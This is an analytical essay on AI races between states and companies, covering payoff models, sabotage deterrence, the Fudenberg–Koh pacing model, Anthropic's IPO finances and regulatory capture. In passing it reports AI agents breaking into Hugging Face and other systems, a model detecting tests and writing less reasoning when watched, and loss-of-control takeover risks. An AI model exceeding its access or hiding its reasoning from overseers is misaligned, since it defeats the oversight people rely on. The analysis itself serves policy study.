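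Neither reading establishes what China would do if the United States held back, which is what the United States most needs to know. A country that saw no hope of overtaking the leader might behave very differently if the leader stopped. In their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own choice affects the odds. A state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, so if the United States raced because it mistakenly believed China would, it could cause China to race.

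### Three barriers to winning

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should expect a race to end badly, because a state gains from winning only if it avoids a war, keeps control of its AI, and survives the effects on its own politics.

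If an American project threatened to leave China unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack, China would have reason to stop the project early, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. The conflict could then escalate. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and each has a problem. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would show up in energy use, construction and supply chains. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Better security could help the United States keep its lead by preventing China from stealing its models, but it would also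 give China more reason to attack.

The likelihood of such a war is much less certain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players were not risking their own cities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's programme. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it never did so. It did, however, accept a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

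They also describe how a race could cause a war that nobody planned. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where tension is already high. These dangers would exist even if nobody believed in superintelligence, so they are harder to dismiss than the danger of a deliberate strike.

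Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped control, so a government that expects a decisive advantage should expect a loss of control to be correspondingly severe. That is hard to dispute. They also argue, without estimating the probability, that the government should expect a loss of control to be more likely, because getting far ahead of every rival's AI implies very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop controls. This is less certain, since a state might also pull ahead gradually. They think a gradual lead is unlikely because rivals would see the result coming and interfere, and because knowledge would spread.

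Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI progresses twice as fast, each generation of systems is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before something stronger replaces it. AI systems might do the safety work faster too, but under competition a state would be tempted to use them to make AI more capable instead. A state that won the race safely would still face other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Technical work on making AI follow human intentions directly removes only the risk of takeover.

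The last barrier is domestic, because an AI that could defeat foreign armies could also help whoever controls it, such as a company, a project leader or part of the security services, to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that supporters of racing want to protect. This risk matters greatly to citizens but is less likely to deter a government, since leaders who expect to hold the power themselves may welcome its concentration. Even an authoritarian leader, though, would have good reason to fear that the subordinate running the system would use it to take power.

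Rendall and colleagues also list three risks, but they include losing the race instead of the domestic risk. At most one country can win, and if American policy provokes China into a race it would not otherwise have entered, China may win it.

Katzke and Futerman infer a trust dilemma from their three barriers, because each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than face those dangers. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument depends on states preferring mutual restraint to racing alone. That preference requires the barriers to be high even for a state that races alone, which would have more time for safety than two close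 rivals. A government that thought it would probably get past all three barriers would prefer to race alone.

### How decisive would the advantage be?

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it brought a very rapid jump in military capability and overcame other countries' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from lesser dominance, such as having a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its missiles intact. AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that countries could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply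 that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. But if people can't judge what superintelligence could do, they also can't be confident that it would overcome nuclear deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals, as supporters of racing seem to assume. They argue it is at least as plausible that a state with AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a state would have to get far ahead to dominate. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and factories and robots improve more slowly than software. A follower can also learn from the leader's models or steal them. AI companies were at level two or three on a five-level security scale in 2025, and keeping out a determined major power requires level five.

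None of this rules out a decisive advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, but it does suggest that the winner's advantage depends on who loses. A loser with a surviving nuclear arsenal keeps much of its independence unless superintelligence can neutralise the arsenal, whereas a much smaller technological lead could leave a loser without one unable to resist the winner.

The doubts about decisive advantage also weaken part of the case against racing. If no lead is decisive, a rival has less reason to start a war to stop another country from gaining one, and a country that falls behind has less to fear. Katzke and Futerman describe a world where the prize and the dangers are both enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a world with a smaller prize may be more likely, and some of the dangers would be smaller there too. A government should therefore not give full weight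 to both the doubts about decisive advantage and the warnings about the dangers of racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments by starting from a supporter's payoffs and revising them. The numbers are one state's own payoffs, and only their order is meant seriously:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
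| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, although the paper presents this row as the point where racing stops being the dominant choice. The trust dilemma appears only in the last row, so the conclusion depends on cooperation being worth more than merely not racing, for instance because rivals share safety research and enforce common rules. The paper subtracts the dangers of haste only when both states race, although a state that races alone also runs some of them. If racing alone were worth 2 in the third row, joint restraint would be the best outcome and the trust dilemma would appear there, before cooperation added anything.

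Taken literally, the numbers in the last row imply that a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The better choice can also depend on whether the state can influence its rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that China will hold back, regardless of what the government itself does. Racing then gets it 1.4 on average, and holding back gets it 1. But if its own restraint would raise that chance to 40%, holding back would get it 2 on average, which is more than it would get by racing.

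### A larger prize and a greater danger

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, which would make winning the race more valuable. In Chan and colleagues' central case, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a three-month lead is then equivalent to two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Faster progress also leaves less time to notice that something is going wrong, which raises the chance that nobody wins.

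Abraham and colleagues' model makes it possible to compare the two effects. As before, the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the chance that a country at normal pace beats an accelerating one and A − B is what winning adds. The expected damage can be written as

damage = q × L

where q is the chance of a loss of control that racing adds and L is how bad a loss of control would be, with the difference between total victory and total defeat as the unit. If the damage is larger than the gain, it follows from the model that a country should hold back when the chance of its rival doing so is above the gain divided by the damage. If it is smaller, no amount of trust is enough.

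The inputs below are invented. In the ordinary race, a careful country still wins 40% of the time, and winning is worth 0.3. In an explosion, it wins only 10% of the time, and winning is worth 1.

| | Gain | Added risk (q) | A country races even against a restrained rival if L is below | Trust needed at L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 0.03 | 1% | 3 | 60% |
| Explosion, fairly easy to control | 0.40 | 5% | 8 | no amount is enough |
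| Explosion, hard to control | 0.40 | 15% | 2.7 | 53% |
| Explosion, very hard to control | 0.40 | 30% | 1.3 | 27% |

The explosion multiplies the gain by about 13, so it makes racing more attractive only if it multiplies the added risk by less than that. In this example, the explosion makes racing less attractive if the added risk exceeds about 13%.

Unlike the damage, though, the gain from racing is limited. Between equal rivals, racing can add at most half the difference in value between total victory and total defeat, because each would have won half the time anyway. A government that considers a loss of control ten times as bad as that full difference would not race against a restrained rival if racing added more than 5 percentage points of risk, however decisive the victory. The Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues fear could return, is at the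 other extreme. If L is 1, racing in an explosion is worthwhile until the added risk reaches 40%. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million when asked what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test.

All this applies when the rival is holding back. If the rival is already racing, the danger in this model exists whether or not the state joins, and an explosion only increases what the state loses by staying out, here from 0.03 to 0.40. If an explosion would be hard enough to control, it therefore makes an agreement more valuable but also increases what a state loses if it is the only one to keep the agreement.

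Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk racing adds. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a loss of control would be the default result of fully automating AI research at full speed, but they give no calculation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but the survey does not measure how much of that danger racing would cause.

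Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work is the best argument for racing, because it would secure the larger prize while reducing the danger. But a three-month lead allows at most three months of slower work, even if it represents years of progress. That might be enough time for safety research if AI systems do it at many times human speed, but not for the legislation, public debate or treaty that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think several of the dangers require. The government must also recognise when to slow down and be willing to do it, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They add that the plan requires China to wait quietly while the United States builds the system and then dictates terms.

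### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not wait, and that the threat of sabotage already deters any bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. If one state tries to build superintelligence first, its rivals have reason to disable the project because they face domination if it succeeds and possibly extinction if the state loses control.

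Rivals would begin with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might never detect the sabotage. If covert sabotage failed, rivals could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, strike data centres with missiles. A state could build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the site, and rivals could act before it opened.

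The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing, but it deters a state only if a failed attempt leaves that state worse off than not trying, through wasted money, damage and the risk of a wider war. Suppose an explosion has a 5% added risk and an L of 3, so that racing alone is worth 0.25 more than joint restraint. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the project, and stopping it merely puts everyone back where they were, racing is still worth 0.05 more. A loss from failure of about 6% of the difference between total victory and total defeat would be enough to remove that advantage.

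The threat also improves the position of a state that holds back, because if it can disable its rival's project, it has a way to avoid defeat without racing. The case for racing assumes that such a state is helpless once its rival goes ahead.

Critics doubt that rivals would detect an intelligence explosion in time to respond. Better algorithms are harder to see than large data centres, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states will eventually be able to surpass today's best AI without a huge data centre. An explosion driven by software alone would be especially hard to detect, since the building and the chips would look the same from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or an iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies, and that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Companies may be that easy to spy on, but a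 state project could use AI to find and fix its own security flaws.

Better defences would also make escalation more likely. If spying and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that wrongly suspected a hidden breakthrough might use them. Cyberattacks may not be enough even now, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that few have done severe, targeted damage in wars. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. To limit the danger, they propose that rivals make clear in advance how they would respond, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a race could lead to nuclear escalation too, and they cannot say which danger is greater.

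It is also unclear which AI projects would provoke an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI research becomes a bid for dominance gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers. This distinction may not hold for an intelligence explosion, because a company could use the same chips to serve customers and automate its research. Governments would also have to agree roughly on what is dangerous, because a state that does not believe its rivals fear superintelligence has no reason to expect them to attack.

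Hendrycks and colleagues do not present the standoff as permanent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it might provide more time. The risk of sabotage weighs most against a conspicuous national programme like the one the Commission proposed, and least against gradual automation inside a company that already runs large data centres. An explosion currently seems more likely to begin through such gradual automation.

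### Leading, trailing and non-racing states

A leading state is the main target for theft and sabotage. With a comfortable lead, it can hold back somewhat without an agreement, but the possibility of an intelligence explosion limits how long. If it is six months ahead and pauses for longer than that, a rival could start the explosion first. It can therefore safely pause alone for somewhat less than six months, since it also needs time to notice that the rival has caught up and to respond. To pause for longer, it needs some assurance about what the rival is doing. A state can hold back in this way and still keep a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a separate goal from reaching superintelligence first.

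A trailing state usually loses an open race, so an agreement is worth more to it than to the leader. If it can steal the leader's models, it can stay close while spending much less. Otherwise, it has strong reasons to seek an agreement or prepare sabotage. The danger grows when the trailing state is close enough to gamble on a shortcut, or when it sees that the leader is about to succeed and decides to act while it still can. It has more reason to wait if it expects its arsenal to survive.

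A state that is not racing cannot win, so in Abraham and colleagues' terms it gains nothing and any added risk is a loss. But a close ally of the United States may prefer a clear American victory to a long contest if it expects protection and a share of the benefits. Russia could lose its nuclear deterrent, and Katzke and Futerman name it, along with China, as a state that might see an American project as a threat to its existence.

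Most non-racing states can do little to stop a race, but they can make themselves less vulnerable to one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach even for the United States. It would become more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to win the race or slow it. Non-racing states can also pay for safety research and give the results away. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. Similarly, they note, the United States had reason to share information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

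## Estimating what a company would gain or lose by racing

Most of what a company can win by racing is money, so its gains and losses are easier to estimate than a state's. Anthropic's are the best documented, because it had to publish its finances and list its risks before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so management may think some of the listed risks are unlikely.

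### What a slower company would lose

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and the operating loss was only $693 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, with an operating loss of $567 million.

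More than 80% of this revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If Anthropic paused for six months, it would lose less than 80% of its sales, because many customers who now move from an old Claude to a new one would keep the old one. The loss would depend on how many left for a rival, and leaving is getting easier. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. The price of a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

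Investors also react to slower growth. In October, unnamed investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. TechCentral.ie attributes the lower expectations to a fall in quarterly revenue growth from 145% to 45%. The drop in valuation is a rough measure of what one slower quarter can cost, but shares in other AI companies were falling too. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at a price that valued it at about $2 trillion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) gives a closing price 17% above the offer price, which works out at roughly $1.75 trillion.

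Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. According to TechCentral.ie, it must pay at least $417 billion of this however the business performs. Payments to SpaceXAI alone will reach about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Slowing research would normally save a company money, but these contracts take away much of the saving. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because customers pay by use while many of its costs are fixed.

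But Anthropic could still afford a pause. As long as demand for computing exceeds supply, it can switch chips from training to serving customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion in hand before the listing, which brought in about $79 billion more. The total is more than the whole SpaceXAI contract. Several months of slower progress would therefore not bankrupt the company, though a lasting fall in growth might. Google and Meta could more easily afford a pause because they could rely on advertising revenue, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

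Rodriguez (2026) adds that a company that holds back can lose its best researchers as well as customers and investors. Anthropic could also lose employees by racing, because many of its 5,300 employees joined for its safety mission. The company told investors that employees might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values.

All these losses grow as AI takes over research because, as Rodriguez explains, a rival's AI systems might then make as much progress during a one-month pause as now takes several months. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve it.

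### What racing could cost the company

Victims of an accident could sue, but that threat gives a company less reason to be careful than it seems to, because no company can pay out more than it owns, and the victims bear the rest. Insurance could give it another reason, since insurers would charge a reckless company higher premiums before anything went wrong. That incentive disappears if no insurer will cover the risk, and Anthropic conceded in its prospectus, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

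A company that loses control of its AI could lose its customers' trust, but there is little sign yet that customers punish this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic still struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, mainly because customers were less satisfied with Anthropic's models. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one quarter and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models.

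Governments can punish a company for caution as well as recklessness. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow every lawful use of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, whoever wins in court.

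Nolan also mentions nationalisation among the political risks. This could limit what a company gains from winning the race to an intelligence explosion, because a government would be very unlikely to leave a decisive strategic advantage in private hands. A company might therefore keep much less of the gains than a state would, even if it ran the same risk of a loss of control.

The largest loss a company could suffer is its own destruction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If that happened, he and his six co-founders would lose their lives as well as their shares, which are worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. But the company's accounts can't record a loss greater than the value of the company.

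### The part of the loss that falls on others

A company can expect to profit from taking a risk even when society's expected loss is far larger than the company's gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion can gain $50 billion by taking a 1% risk of ruin. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so its expected net gain is $40 billion. If the same disaster would cost society $500 trillion, society's expected loss is $5 trillion, a hundred times the $50 billion the company could gain.

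The highest risk worth taking is the gain divided by the loss:

| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Highest risk worth taking for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A company worth $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| A company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 5% |
| A company worth $2 trillion | $2 trillion | 2.5% |
| Society | $500 trillion | 0.01% |

Society may also gain from faster progress. If its total gain were ten times the company's, its limit would rise to 0.1%, still a fiftieth of the 5% limit for the company worth $1 trillion. The people who run the company may also care about more than its share price. If they valued their own lives and their families' at another $9 trillion, the company's limit would fall to 0.5%.

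The table also shows why a struggling laggard may gamble when a successful frontrunner would not. But while a high valuation gives a company more to lose in a disaster, it also makes slowing down more expensive, because it usually depends on expected growth.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

A company's choice also depends on what its rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would limit their pace without a government making them. In their model, each firm can watch the other and change course at any time.

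Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year of development at full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research or how well prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can affect.

A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters occur, and it may increase with the distance above the threshold. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. Because the danger depends only on the more capable firm's position, a firm that is behind adds nothing to it and cannot reduce it by slowing down.

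Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always go at full speed, with a set of pacing strategies. Under those strategies, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may first race to a chosen distance above the threshold, and then it pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. If the leader reaches the threshold before the follower catches up, it moves along the threshold at speed g. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, pace at g if they are on it, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are far above it.

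The follower has a reason to hurry even though both firms are heading for a slowdown. The leader gives up its lead by slowing down, so it is more willing to do so if the follower catches up quickly and leaves it with less of a lead to lose.

Which strategies are equilibria depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | only racing |
| from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | racing or pacing |
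| above (1 − g)α | only pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance, λ in these formulas is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

With a constant hazard, each cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) a year. If the leader slows alone, it gives up (1 − g)α a year, because its rival keeps advancing. A firm gains by slowing when the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up.

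### A worked case with a constant hazard

Suppose the firms discount future profits at 12% a year, so r = 0.12. When both race, each firm's profit grows by 10% a year, so α − β = 0.10. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, so g = 0.5. Starting level on the threshold, each firm's expected profits, as a multiple of its current annual profit, are worth

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.07 ≈ 14.3

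both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.02 + λ)

Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 5% a year, and both firms prefer pacing when it is higher. The firms would therefore tolerate a lot of danger before they preferred pacing. At 4% a year, there is a 33% chance of disaster within ten years, but racing is still worth 16.7 and pacing only 14.3.

Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster has no time limit. If it applied to ten years of racing, the hazard would be 1.1% to 2.9% a year, and two firms like these would race. The hazard in the model could be higher, because it covers anything that ends both firms' profits, including a permanent shutdown after a lesser accident, while his estimate covers only the destruction of humanity.

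Whether the firms actually pace depends on α and β separately. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 15%:

| Hazard a year | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.0 | 14.3 | only racing |
| 10% | 8.3 | 14.3 | racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.5 | 14.3 | only pacing |

At a 10% hazard, both firms would be much better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other still races, so the danger is the same and the slower firm loses business. A leader that slows down removes the danger until its rival catches up, but it gives up 15% growth a year to avoid a 10% hazard. So if its rival never slows down, the leader does better by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race.

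In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. If the rival had been willing to pace at that point, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

This middle range is a trust dilemma. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin says the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but if each would slow down once assured that the other would, they are in a trust dilemma too. Similarly, according to Rodriguez, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

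The range where firms can be stuck in a race they both dislike is (1 − g)β wide. It is wider when rivals compete for the same customers. If α were 0.60 and β were 0.50, profits would still grow by 10% a year when both firms raced, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 30%. Vercel's users switch models easily, which suggests that β may be large in practice.

Starting above the threshold makes restraint harder. Two evenly matched firms following the pacing strategies would wait up to 4.3 years for safety to catch up at a 10% hazard, but only 1.3 years at a 6% hazard. If safety would take longer than that, they would race, because waiting would mean years of danger without growth. Anthropic warned investors that its AI systems' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to make them safe. The model predicts that profit-seeking firms will stop waiting if the gap between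 capabilities and safety becomes too large.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Faster AI research makes pacing harder to sustain. If automation doubled the firms' full speed and left safety progress unchanged, the cutoffs would triple to 15% and 45% (the model then requires a discount rate above 20%). As with states, an intelligence explosion would make racing less attractive only if it raised the danger more than it raised the gain. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. If the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, impatient firms are more inclined to race, because the worst danger comes later. A company that needs fast growth to pay its bills may behave like an impatient one.

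### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the analysis so far, each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. To allow for AI models that companies use only internally, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it.

A firm that secretly starts racing can gain L × (1 − g) in capability, where L is the lag before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap. A longer lag makes this permanent lead larger and cheating more tempting. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag.

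Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last with the inputs used here:

| | Hazard of 6% | Hazard of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.30, β = 0.20 | 1.4 years | 7.7 years |
| α = 0.60, β = 0.50 | 6.5 months | 2.4 years |

Most of these limits on the lag are generous, and secrecy matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for the firms to prefer pacing. Automated research would shorten the limits, because a firm could build the same hidden lead in less time. Once the actual lag exceeds the limit, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

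With a lag of any length, racing also remains an equilibrium for two firms that start level, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator (an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access).

The model treats an internal system as harmless until the firm deploys it. That is doubtful for an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a company. Anthropic warned investors that misaligned AI models in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into later ones. If hidden systems are dangerous immediately, a cheating firm takes on risk before it earns anything from them, so cheating is less attractive than the formula implies. But its rival is then exposed to a danger it doesn't know about.

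### How well the assumptions fit

The model leaves out outside entrants, which is probably its most important omission. If two leading companies halved their speed and an open-model developer four months behind continued at full speed, it would catch up after eight months. The companies would then have given up growth without keeping AI at a safe level. In practice, the outsider might take longer, since followers learn from leaders and would have less to copy. Even so, an agreement between two companies would probably last months, not years, unless it expanded to include whoever was catching up.

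There are also more than two firms near the front. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyze that case, but pacing would probably be harder, because a leader's slowdown reduces the danger only until its fastest rival passes it. More firms would also have to monitor one another. But in the model only the most capable firm's position creates danger, so an agreement does not need to include companies that are still far behind.

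Anthropic's warnings partly support the assumption that a disaster at one company would hurt them all. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. But less serious accidents might harm only the company responsible and send its customers to a rival. That would give each company a reason to be careful whatever the others did, and the model understates that reason.

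The assumption that both firms know the hazard is harder to defend. If their estimates differ, the less worried firm can decide the outcome for both, as with two governments. To pace along the safety threshold without risk, the firms must also know where it is, and measuring it may become harder as AI improves. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Anthropic has warned investors that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline.

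In the model, development costs nothing, so a company saves nothing by slowing down. That is unrealistic for most industries, but more realistic for a company that has already committed to years of computing bills.

Finally, not every AI company has to maximise profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to make Anthropic race, though they can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones when it needs money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on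 the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training for as long as safety required and not to give in to business pressure. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms count any of society's losses. In the worked case, at a hazard of 2% a year, racing is worth 25 times a firm's current annual profit and pacing 14.3 times. For both firms to prefer pacing, the people in control would have to count a disaster as a further loss of 75 times current annual profit, about five times what the firm is worth when both pace.

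## Asking who profits from restraint

A company that would lose customers if it slowed down alone may benefit if everyone has to slow down, and a state may benefit if only its rival has to. Somebody who recommends restraint may therefore want safety, an advantage over competitors, or both. Motives are hard to observe, but anyone can work out from a proposal who would lose by it.

### A slowdown that keeps the leader in front

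Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes its industry's rules to protect itself instead of the public. Accusations of it in AI go back at least to 2023, when the venture capitalist Bill Gurley complained about it on stage (Mollman, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, 2023). The accusations multiplied in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

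Some critics think Anthropic wants too much regulation. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford the safety tests Amodei wants, and that limits on open models would push their users towards paid services like Anthropic's. The investor Ben Horowitz also opposes such limits in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), where he calls open models critical for security and competition. But Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), thinks Anthropic wants too little. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and leave the industry to regulate itself. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission held companies liable for the harm they cause.

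Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that, according to a leak in October, Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. This fits Karpf's accusation better than Miller's, because a company would ask for weaker rules if it wanted ones it could comfortably follow, but would have little reason to if it wanted to overburden its competitors. A sincere company might also promote a weak bill if it thought nothing stronger could pass.

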